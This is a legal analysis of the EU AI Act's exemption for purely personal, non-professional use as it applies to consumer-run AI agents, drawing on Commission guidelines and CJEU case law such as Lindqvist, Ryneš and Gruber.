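# The EU AI Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use and AI agents run by consumers

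## The AI Act's roles and the personal agent

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have started to apply in stages since. The Act regulates how companies and public bodies supply AI systems in the EU and how people and organisations use them. However, a person who uses an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes is exempt from the duties the Act places on users.

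That exception is easy to apply to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. It is harder to apply to someone whose AI agent phones strangers or delegates work to companies' agents, because a business that did the same might have duties to the people its agent deals with. Whether anyone has those duties when the user is a private individual depends on how the Act assigns them.

### Providers and deployers

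The Act assigns duties by role. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, lists providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the authorised representatives of foreign providers. The Act calls all of these "operators". Article 2 also lists affected persons located in the EU, who are not operators. Provider and deployer are the roles that matter most for personal agents.

A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Supply can take two forms, according to *Article 3 Definitions*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's glossary. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives its app away as part of its business still places it on the market. Putting into service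 means supplying a system for first use directly to the deployer, or for the supplier's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose. This includes a company that builds a tool in-house and never sells it.

The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. A company's advertising therefore helps determine what its system is for in law. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside that purpose which a provider could have expected, whether it results from human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems.

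A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". The Act does not define authority, which matters when one agent calls on another. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool under its own brand to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the job applicants are affected persons. If the chain had built the tool for itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

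The definition of deployer in Article 3(4) excludes cases where the system is "used in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) has a similar effect. Under it, the Act "does not apply to obligations of deployers who are natural persons" (human beings, not companies) using AI systems "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity".

Article 3(4) excludes private users from the definition of deployer, while Article 2(10) treats them as deployers but exempts them from deployers' obligations. The word "purely" and the limit to natural persons appear only in Article 2(10). Together, the two provisions form the personal exemption, which covers the obligations of deployers and does not change those of providers.

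Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and deployers based outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. An American company that offers an agent to consumers in Lisbon is therefore covered.

### Risk tiers and dates

The duties of a provider or deployer depend on the risk that the system poses. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The second covers high-risk systems, which carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The third covers systems that pose a transparency risk, which fall under Article 50. All other systems pose minimal or no risk. Duties from more than one level can apply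 to the same system, such as a high-risk system that also talks to people.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Article 6(1) and Annex I cover AI in products that EU product legislation already regulates, and the Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Article 6(2) and Annex III cover sensitive uses, such as exam scoring, credit scoring and CV sorting for recruitment. Under certain conditions, Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that assessment before supplying the system.

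The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts four transparency obligations in Article 50, two for providers and two for deployers. The providers' duties cover systems that interact directly with people, which the firm says include AI agents, and systems that generate content. The deployers' duties include labelling deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties but kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50, with a short transition for one of that article's duties. After these amendments, the dates that matter for personal agents are as follows.

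| Date of application | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the definitions and the personal exemption; the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 and most of the Act's remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibition on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material; the duty in Article 50(2) to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
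| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

In December 2026, the transparency duties apply, but the high-risk duties do not yet. According to a press release from the European Commission (2026), its enforcement powers and those of the national market surveillance authorities apply from 2 August 2026. The duties for Annex III systems would have applied from the same date, but the amending regulation postponed them. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

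Some high-risk systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. One lawfully supplied unit is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A recruitment agent that a company launches in early 2027 could therefore remain free of the high-risk duties in 2028. It is unclear how long that protection lasts for software revised every few months, since the recital on the rule gives no test for what counts as significant. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

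Much of the guidance on Article 50 comes from the Commission, and it is not law. Article 96 instructs the Commission to issue guidelines on the Act. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), of 20 July, approved the text of the Article 50 guidelines but left formal adoption until all the language versions were ready, and stated that the guidelines would apply only from then. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the web page that carries them, had nearly all of those versions when it was updated on 5 November. The page describes the guidelines as adopted but gives no date for their formal adoption.

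The guidelines are non-binding whether or not they are adopted, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The law firms DLA Piper and William Fry both make these points, the latter in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). The guidelines still matter in practice because Article 99(1) requires the Member States to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set rules on penalties and enforce them. A company that departs from the guidelines may turn out to be right, but it may have to litigate to prove it. The guidelines also bear directly on private users, because they include a section on deployers who act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity (European Commission, 2026).

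### Agents and subagents

An ordinary chatbot produces text for its user to read. An AI agent also acts. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an analysis for companies that supply agents, identify five features that set agents apart:

- An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and decides their order.
- It calls on external tools such as databases, web browsers and other software.
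- It carries out intermediate steps without asking a human to approve each one.
- It changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or making a payment.
- It checks the results and adjusts its plan.

Personal agents vary in how much the human decides during a task. Some ask for confirmation before every action, and others run from start to finish without human input.

For example, a user might ask an agent to arrange a weekend away. The language model inside the agent drafts a plan, which might be to check the calendar, find a train, find a hotel and book both. It puts the train before the hotel because the arrival time limits the choice of hotel. For each step, the model issues a function call, a structured request that ordinary software executes, such as a search of a rail company's timetable. The software returns the result to the model. If the trains are full, the model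 can try another day or ask the user what to do.

Sometimes the system an agent calls is itself an agent. The first agent, now an orchestrator, sends a description of the sub-task, and the second plans and carries out its own steps and returns a result. The orchestrator may receive only that result, with no information about how the second agent reached it. Several systems, possibly from several companies, have then worked on one instruction from the user.

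A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a private individual by acting on other systems or contacting other people. The agent platform is the company that offers the personal agent under its own name. A subagent is an agent that the personal agent uses for part of a task, and a subagent company is a business that supplies or runs a commercial subagent. The Act uses none of these terms, so each company's duties depend on whether it is a provider, a deployer or both.

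In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its official AI Act Service Desk help site, the European Commission notes that people use the word "agent" inconsistently and that the law does not define it. The Act does not treat agents as a separate category, but an agent will usually be an AI system and will usually contain a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission concludes that the existing definitions of both are enough to cover agents, so the ordinary rules apply. It highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, the transparency duties of Article 50, and the high-risk requirements for agents that qualify as high-risk.

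Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which includes agents that seek approval at each step as well as those that never do. It also requires outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and an agent that sends messages or moves money plainly has such outputs. The reasoning seems sound, but it establishes only that the Act applies to agents, not which company holds which role when several agents work on one task.

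The model and the agent also need to be treated separately. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent platform builds on another company's model, the model provider has its own obligations under Chapter V of the Act, and the agent's provider is responsible for the agent as a system. The agent provider's duties depend on the field in which the agent operates, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III. A customer-service agent is normally subject only to transparency duties under the Act, but becomes high-risk if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions.

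The official position may still change. The European Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary" because the technology is recent and changing fast. Nannini and colleagues quoted the same phrase in April 2026, when they found no guidance specifically on agents from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The July guidelines have since partly filled that gap by covering how agents must identify themselves to people, but only for Article 50. Nannini and colleagues also report that earlier legal scholarship found the Act's assumption of fixed roles hard to apply where systems delegate work to one another, as a personal agent does when it calls on a subagent.

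### Anna's three tasks

The example of Anna, a hypothetical private individual living in the EU, illustrates these roles. She has an account with an agent platform, which offers a personal agent under its own name and runs it on its own servers. She has not built or altered the agent. She uses it only for private purposes and gives it three tasks.

She first asks the agent to book a table for dinner. It phones the restaurant, a member of staff answers, and the agent makes the booking in a synthetic voice, without using a subagent.

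Next she wants to know what life insurance would cost her. Her agent contacts an agent that an insurer runs, gives it the details it asks for, and returns with a quote.

The last task is to help Anna find a nanny to employ in her own home. Her agent sends several people's applications to a recruitment subagent, a commercial product that a subagent company offers to businesses and other agents. The subagent ranks the candidates, and the personal agent shows Anna the list. The candidates did not choose either agent, and their ranking may determine whom Anna invites to an interview.

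## What the exemption removes and what it leaves in force

The personal exemption removes a person's duties, but the AI system they use stays regulated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (C(2026) 5054, 20 July 2026, paragraph 20) illustrate this with a personal Christmas card for which someone uses an AI system to make deepfakes, which are artificial pictures that resemble real people and falsely appear authentic. The provider of the system must mark the pictures in a machine-readable format under Article 50(2). The private sender does not have to disclose that the pictures are artificial, although a business sending such a card would have to do so under Article 50(4).

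The missing label is meant to inform people who look at the picture, and the provider's mark, which software can detect, does not replace it. Friends who receive a printed card may be unable to tell that the picture is fake.

The provider's duties also do not depend on who the customer is. The European Commission expects providers to ensure that their systems inform people "irrespective of who the deployers or other users of the system are". When Anna's agent phones the restaurant, Article 50(1) still requires the provider to have designed the agent so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 places no matching duty on deployers, so Anna has none to be exempted from.

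The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices discuss the personal exemption in section 2.5.4. They give the example of an emotion recognition system intended for private use, for instance by an autistic person. The system remains high-risk and its provider must comply with the Act in full, but the person who uses it privately has none of the specific duties of a deployer. A company therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by selling only to consumers.

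### The duties that fall away

Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, and Article 26 contains the main ones. The 2026 amendments did not change that article. It requires a professional deployer of a high-risk system to do the following:

- Follow the provider's instructions for use, and take technical and organisational measures to make sure of this.
- Assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority.
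- Ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.
- Monitor the system. If its use may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents.
- Keep the logs that the system generates automatically, where they are under its control, for at least six months.
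- Tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at their workplace.
- Tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them or to help make those decisions.

The last of these duties, in Article 26(11), is separate from the transparency duties of Article 50. The European Commission notes that the two concern different information, although a deployer may combine them in one notice. Article 86 also gives people a right, in most cases, to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them. They can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

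A private user under the exemption has none of these duties. If Anna herself used a high-risk system to choose a nanny, and the exemption covered her search, she would not have to tell the candidates about it or check the ranking, and they could not demand an explanation from her under Article 86. The difference is theoretical for now, because the duties in Article 26 do not apply to anyone until December 2027 at the earliest.

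The transparency duties already apply, so the exemption has a practical effect here. Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to such a system that it is operating. Emotion recognition includes inferring someone's intentions from biometric data. Suppose Anna's agent phones the private seller of a second-hand bicycle and analyses his voice to estimate how keen he is to sell. Anna would not have to tell him, although a dealer using the same function would.

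Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, with a lighter regime for artistic, satirical and similar works. Deployers must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or manipulated by AI, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Neither duty applies to uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

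The exemption also removes the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which matters least to private users because they rarely have staff to train. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others operating AI systems for them had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in July 2026, mainly because of the burden on smaller companies. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Without the exemption, Anna might have owed a brief explanation to a relative who operated the agent for her, but hardly more.

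### Whether the two wordings conflict

Article 2(10) applies to Anna only if she is a deployer, but on a literal reading of Article 3(4) she is not one. The European Commission applies Article 2(10) anyway and notes in a footnote that the definition of deployer excludes the same users.

The choice does not affect the duties listed above, because Anna is free of them either way. It matters more where the Act mentions deployers for other reasons. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows several such places among the definitions. The "recall" of an AI system means getting back, or disabling, a system "made available to deployers". "Instructions for use" are information the provider gives to the deployer. The definition of "putting into service" also refers to supply to the deployer.

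If private users were never deployers, these definitions would produce odd results. A market surveillance authority could not order the recall of an AI product from consumers, and the information that comes with a consumer product would not count as instructions for use. A volunteer group that gave an AI system to private individuals, outside any commercial activity, would neither place it on the market nor put it into service. The EU's legislators probably did not want any of this. A court could avoid these results by treating private users as deployers in these definitions and reading Article 2(10) as removing their duties.

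The literal reading also affects penalties. Article 99(1) requires Member States to lay down penalties for infringements by operators, and Article 3(8) includes deployers among the operators. A private user who is not a deployer and has no other role under the Act is not an operator, so it would be hard to base a fine under the Act on that person's conduct.

The word "purely" appears only in Article 2(10), which could matter when someone uses AI for a task that is partly private and partly for work. That person would have a weak argument that Article 3(4) covers the task because it requires only a personal non-professional activity, not a purely personal one. If Article 3(4) were enough by itself, "purely" would have no effect, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect. The European Commission requires the person to act in both a personal and a non-professional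 capacity, which the next section examines.

The restriction to natural persons probably makes little difference, because Article 3(4) excludes only activity that is personal as well as non-professional, and it is hard to see how an association's activity could be personal. An amateur choir registered as an association would therefore probably not fall outside Article 3(4), even if its activities are not professional.

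### Where the two wordings came from

The mismatch probably results from how the negotiators combined different drafts. The Commission's April 2021 proposal put the exclusion only in the definition of "user", its term for what is now the deployer. That definition left out anyone using an AI system in the course of a personal non-professional activity.

The Council, which represents the Member States' governments, adopted its negotiating position in December 2022. It put an exemption into the article on scope, limited it to natural persons and added the word "purely". However, private users would still have had to comply with Article 52 of the draft, which contained the transparency duties now in Article 50. The sender of the Christmas card would therefore probably have had to disclose the deepfake, unless the card counted as a creative work.

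In its June 2023 position, the European Parliament replaced "user" with "deployer" and kept the exclusion for personal, non-professional use in the definition. The adopted Act keeps that exclusion and the Council's rule on scope, but drops the Council's exception for transparency. Recital 13 restates the exclusion but does not explain it or why the exception was dropped.

This history supports the Commission's answer in the Christmas card example. An earlier draft kept the transparency duties for private users, but the final text does not. A court that imposed those duties on private users would go against both the wording and the drafting history.

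### The prohibitions in Article 5

The exemption is harder to apply to Article 5, which bans certain AI practices. Most of its prohibitions cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and they do not specify who the user is. For example, Article 5(1)(e) bans the use of AI systems that build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet. A hobbyist could do this at home with someone else's software. Whether the ban applies to the hobbyist depends on whether a ban on use counts as one of the "obligations of deployers" that Article 2(10) removes.

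One reasonable reading is that the exemption leaves Article 5's prohibitions in force for personal use. The Act requires deployers to follow instructions and keep logs because of their role, whereas Article 5 bans conduct that the EU considers unacceptable. People whose faces are collected for a facial recognition database suffer the same intrusion whether a company or a hobbyist collects them.

The wording of Article 2, however, suggests that the exemption for private users also lifts the prohibitions in Article 5. Paragraph 12, which exempts open-source systems, does not extend to systems that fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Paragraph 10, which exempts private users, contains no such limit, although the legislators evidently knew how to write one.

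The Commission's 2025 guidelines also apply the exemption to the Act's prohibitions. They treat the ban on use as an obligation on deployers, and section 2.5.4 sets out when a private user is exempt from it. The section's main example is a person who uses facial recognition at home to control access and monitor the entrance. That person is exempt from the deployer's obligations even if the law requires them to pass footage to the police. Freelancers, journalists and doctors who use such a system in their work are not exempt.

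The Commission considers that criminal activities can never be purely personal, even if the person neither seeks nor obtains any economic benefit, so the exemption does not cover them. Someone who breaches data protection law, consumer law or national administrative rules without committing a crime can still rely on the exemption, but the law they breached continues to apply. The hobbyist with the facial recognition database would therefore probably fall outside Article 5, unless national law made the scraping a crime, but could still face action under data protection law.

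The exception for crime makes sense as policy, since the Commission would not want a fraudster to claim that a scam was a private matter. Its legal basis is weaker, because neither Article 2(10) nor Article 3(4) mentions crime. The Commission derives the exception from the requirement that the activity be purely personal. The difference between the two provisions could matter most here, because Article 3(4) does not contain the word "purely". A defendant could therefore argue that a person acting alone, for no gain, is not a deployer even when the act is criminal.

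The exception also has strange consequences. Criminal law differs between the Member States, so the same private use of an AI system could fall under the Act in one country and outside it in another. If committing a crime makes a private user an ordinary deployer, that person also takes on a deployer's other duties, so a fraudster who cloned someone's voice would have to disclose the deepfake to the victim. In practice, the exception matters mainly because it would let authorities apply Article 5 to people who are already committing an offence.

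### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

Whether a ban on use reaches private individuals matters most for the two newest prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, such as for criminal investigations. Private individuals can use "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, to make images of people they know.

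For these two prohibitions, the European Parliament and Council did specify the user. Under the new Article 5(1a)(b), the ban on use applies only to a deployer whose purpose is to make or alter such material. This limit is mainly meant to protect people who did not intend the result. According to recital 12, the ban does not cover accidental generation or lawful uses of a system that lacks proper safeguards. It does cover a deployer who circumvents a lawful system's safeguards to make the banned material.

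But the limit also ties the ban to the term "deployer", which under Article 3(4) does not cover private users. So a person who makes a fake nude of a colleague for private purposes does not breach the new ban. Even if a court treated that person as a deployer, Article 2(10) would probably remove the obligation.

The regulation that introduced the bans supports this reading. It replaced two paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one, but left paragraph 10 unchanged. The recitals repeatedly describe the bans as obligations on providers and deployers. If the legislators had wanted to bind private users, they could have written "any person" instead of "the deployer", or added an exception to Article 2(10).

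The purpose of the bans supports the opposite reading. Recital 11 describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and refers to the severe harm to victims, which is no smaller when the perpetrator acts privately. Recital 15 recognises that the same conduct may be punished under both the AI Act and criminal law, and requires Member States to respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence. This fits the view that private individuals can breach the bans but does not prove it, because a company or its managers could also face both kinds of penalty.

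The Commission's view on crime could close much of the gap. Producing child sexual abuse material is generally a crime in the Member States, so a private individual who used AI to make it could not claim that the activity was purely personal. This is less certain for fake nudes of adults. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires the Member States to criminalise producing certain sexually explicit deepfakes and then making them accessible to the public. It does not require them to criminalise someone who makes such an image and keeps it. Unless national law goes further, that person would probably remain outside the ban on use.

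It is also unclear how far the Commission's view extends to the new bans. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the guidelines published in February 2025 do not cover them. The Commission has since published draft guidelines on the bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027. They are meant to supplement the existing guidelines, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a report on the Romanian news site Ziare.com. That suggests the Commission still stands by its exception for crime, but the new guidelines are not final.

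The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports the Commission's public statement that nobody may place the banned systems on the EU market, put them into service or use them in the EU. The statement is broader than Article 5(1a)(b), which limits the ban on use to deployers with the relevant purpose. A victim who relied on the statement to complain about a private individual would still have to show that the individual was a deployer. Breaches of the bans can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

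The victim has a clearer case against the company behind the app. A provider may not supply a system intended to make the banned material. It also may not supply a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material without significant technical modification. When choosing safeguards, the provider must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which plainly includes misuse by private customers, whether or not the Act binds them. The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards in recital 12, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

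The Commission also directed its first steps at companies. The Brussels Times reported that, on the day the bans took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they prevent nudification apps from spreading through their services and what they do to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones.

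## What counts as a purely personal, non-professional activity

The AI Act does not define a personal, non-professional activity. In paragraph 19 of its non-binding July 2026 guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission treats an activity as professional if a person gains an economic benefit from it "on a regular basis", or if the person is otherwise involved in a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. Running a shop is therefore professional even if it makes a loss every year, and a hobby that brings in money every month may be professional even if the person has no trade.

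The Commission also requires the person to act in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional, so even an unpaid activity can fall outside the exemption if it is not personal. The Commission derives this from the words "purely personal", but that reading makes "purely" nearly redundant, since the phrase "personal, non-professional activity" would already require both. "Purely" makes more sense as a limit on activities that are partly private and partly professional. However, the recital that restates the definition of deployer also omits the word, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 13* shows.

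The Commission gives three examples of exempt use:

- An individual makes deepfakes of members of their own household.
- An individual generates text in a personal capacity, such as a student who uses AI to write homework.
- An individual makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media.

People who act for a professional deployer cannot rely on the exemption. If a shop assistant makes a deepfake advertisement for the shop, the shop has to disclose that it is a deepfake.

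The social media example is the most far-reaching because the Commission sets no limit on the audience. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the audience does matter, because the Commission treats posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as directing it to the EU. This brings deployers outside the EU under the transparency duties. Yet in the Commission's view, a private individual in the EU who posts the same deepfake to the same audience has no duty to label it.

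### Publication to an unlimited audience

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has interpreted a similar exemption in data protection law more strictly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply when a natural person processes personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The two leading cases on this household exemption concern the directive that the GDPR replaced, which used the same words.

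Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda. At the end of 1998 she set up web pages on her home computer to give parishioners easy access to information, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003). *EU court of justices rules against personal data on website* (2003), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that she also posted information about herself and 18 church colleagues, which she meant to be humorous. One remark concerned a colleague's injury and part-time work on medical grounds. The Court held that the exemption covers only activities in the course of people's private or family life. In the passage that Out-Law News quotes, it found that this was "clearly not the case" when someone publishes data on the internet to an indefinite number of people.

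The CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014) concerned a man whose family had suffered attacks by unknown people for several years. He fixed a camera under the eaves of his house, which recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. After someone broke a window with a catapult, he gave the police the recording, which helped to identify two suspects. One suspect questioned whether the camera was lawful. The Czech data protection authority found that Mr Ryneš had recorded passers-by without their consent, without informing them and without reporting the processing.

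The Court held that the household exemption did not cover the camera, because it filmed part of a public space and so pointed outwards from his private setting. The Court read the exemption narrowly because the fundamental right to private life requires that exceptions to data protection go no further than is strictly necessary. The legislators had also written "purely", so an activity that was simply personal did not qualify. The Court did accept that correspondence and address books are purely personal, even when they incidentally concern other people's private lives. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*, a lawyer's note on the case, applies the ruling to the GDPR.

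These cases and the Commission's guidelines can lead to different results for the same act. Suppose a man posts a deepfake video of his neighbour on a public social media account. Under *Lindqvist* he would probably have to comply with the GDPR, but on the Commission's view he has no duty under the AI Act to disclose that the video is fake. In 2025 the Commission also gave the example of a person who uses facial recognition to monitor the entrance to their home, but it did not mention the street. If the camera also covers the pavement, the GDPR applies, but the AI Act's exemption might still apply.

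There is a good case for applying *Lindqvist* to the AI Act. Article 2(10) also contains the word "purely", and the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights. The European Commission explains the transparency duties as a response to deception, misinformation and manipulation at scale. A convincing fake video of a politician misleads viewers just as much if a hobbyist made it. A broadcaster that shows the video does not become a deployer merely by passing it on, so only other rules might require it to add a label. If the hobbyist is exempt, the public could see the fake on television without anyone having had a duty to disclose it under Article 50(4).

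But the two exemptions differ in wording and effect. Data protection law distinguishes a household from the world outside it, so the audience is relevant. The AI Act's exemption depends on whether the activity is professional, and people can address a very large audience non-professionally. The household exemption also takes the processing outside data protection law altogether, whereas the AI Act's exemption leaves the provider's duties in place. There is therefore less reason to keep the AI Act's exemption as narrow as possible.

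The Court also pointed out that data protection law could take account of Mr Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. The AI Act has no comparable general defence for a private individual who loses its exemption while using a high-risk system and becomes subject to the duties in Article 26.

The rule about public spaces would be especially hard to apply to personal agents, because they exist largely to deal with people and systems outside the home. If every activity directed outside the home lost the exemption, Anna's phone call to the restaurant would lose it too, and the exemption would cover little of what these agents do. Her call is closer to the correspondence that the Court accepted as personal in *Ryneš*.

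The Court should therefore adopt the narrow reading of "purely" from *Ryneš*, but it should not hold that publication always ends the exemption. The drafting history supports this, since the legislators dropped the Council's plan to keep the transparency duties for private users. The exemption should depend on the capacity in which someone publishes. A man who posts a fake video of a singer to amuse whoever finds it acts personally, however many people watch, while a volunteer who makes fake videos for a political campaign acts for the campaign, even without pay. The Commission's example is compatible with this distinction, because it refers to individuals who act "in their personal capacity".

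### Mixed purposes

Consumer law has dealt with partly private activities for longer. In *Johann Gruber v Bay Wa AG* (CJEU, 2005), an Austrian farmer bought roof tiles from a German company for a building that served as both home and farm. His family lived in about a dozen rooms, which made up slightly more than 60% of the floor area. The rest included a machine room, fodder silos and space for over 200 pigs. He complained that the tiles varied in colour and wanted to sue in Austria under a rule that lets consumers sue in the country where they live.

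The Court held that the farmer could rely on the rule only if the business use was negligible. It made no difference that the private use was larger. The farmer had to prove that the business use was negligible, and the seller could bring evidence to the contrary.

The CJEU's *Schrems v Facebook* (2018) applied the same rule to a service that people use for years. The privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems had a private Facebook account for photos, chats and posts to about 250 friends. From 2011 he also ran a Facebook page about his lawsuits, lectures and books, some of which earned him money. Facebook argued that he was no longer a consumer and could not sue it in Austria. The Court held that publishing books, lecturing, fundraising and similar activities did not by themselves end a private account user's consumer status. However, he could rely on that status only if his use of Facebook,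 mostly non-professional when he signed up, had not since become "predominately professional".

That last phrase is hard to reconcile with *Gruber*, where a smaller professional share was enough to rule out consumer status, and the Court restated the *Gruber* test in the same judgment. It later applied different tests in different areas of law. *European 'consumer' notion* (2025), a page of case notes on a consumer law blog, describes *YYY*, a 2023 case about a couple who used 35% of a loan to pay debts of one spouse's business and 65% to renovate their house. The Court held that, under the directive on unfair contract terms, a person with mixed purposes is a consumer if the professional purpose does not predominate. It confined the stricter *Gruber* test to rules on which court hears a case and which country's law applies.

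The AI Act should follow the stricter test, although the Act does not concern jurisdiction. An activity that is 35% business is not "purely" personal in any ordinary sense. The generous test in *YYY* defines consumer broadly to protect the weaker party to a contract against a business. That reason does not apply here, because a broad exemption under the AI Act protects the user at the expense of affected persons, who may be weaker still. A margin for negligible professional use is still sensible, because otherwise one work contact in an address book could change someone's legal position.

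For example, Anna might have her agent make a deepfake video of a film star inviting people to her birthday party. The professional purpose is negligible if two of her 60 guests happen to be clients, but not if the party also launches her new shop, even if most of the guests are friends and family. In the case of the shop launch, she would have to disclose the deepfake, subject to the lighter rules for creative works.

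### Selling, letting and investing

The Commission's test of regular economic benefit does not match the consumer cases either, because under those cases a person can make money regularly and remain a consumer. The difference matters for three common ways private individuals earn money.

Suppose Anna's agent sells her old bicycle online and edits the photo so that the frame looks undamaged. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers objects as well as people, so a dealer who did this might have to disclose the edit. Anna does not have to, because a single sale brings no regular benefit. If her agent sells something every week, she counts as a professional under the Commission's wording.

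Anna could reply that she is only clearing out a late parent's house. She is selling possessions, often for less than they cost, and will stop when the house is empty. That argument is persuasive because the sales, though frequent, do not form a business. It would no longer hold if the agent started buying bicycles to resell.

The Court has dealt with a similar problem in deciding who is a "trader" in consumer law. In *Kamenova*, a Bulgarian woman had published eight advertisements for new and second-hand goods on an online platform, Courthouse News reported. The Court left the classification to the national court, but held that neither an intention to make a profit nor the number of advertisements was enough by itself to make her a trader. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, had listed frequency, the level of profit and the level of organisation among the relevant factors, according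 to Gough Square Chambers' *When online sellers become traders*. The same factors could help to distinguish someone clearing out a house from someone running a business under the AI Act.

Letting a room is harder to classify. Rent normally arrives every month, so under the Commission's wording a landlord with one lodger acts professionally. The consumer cases suggest otherwise. In *Zabitoń*, a police officer and a school principal took out a mortgage to buy a home that they planned to let. *European 'consumer' notion* reports that the Court considered they could still be consumers, because they had bought a single property and did not manage property as a profession. According to Chambers' *Defining consumer status*, the Court regarded the purchase as an investment that consolidated their private assets.

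Taking a lodger into her own home is even more closely connected with Anna's private life, since she is choosing someone to share her kitchen. But *Zabitoń* concerned a couple who, as borrowers, needed protection from a bank, whereas a landlord supplies a service to a tenant for money. The AI Act's exemption concerns the user's duties to other people, so the landlord's relationship with the tenant is more relevant. Someone who lets a room once during a holiday can probably rely on the exemption, but someone who lets it all year round would be unwise to do so.

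The Commission's test works worst for investment. Taken literally, it would classify anyone whose savings account pays interest as a professional. In *Petruchová*, a university student had traded in foreign currency through complex financial contracts. The Court held that the sums involved, the risk, her knowledge and her active trading were irrelevant to whether she was a consumer. *European 'consumer' notion* also covers *Lyoness Europe*, where the Court held that refunds and commissions from a shopping loyalty programme do not turn a customer into a trader.

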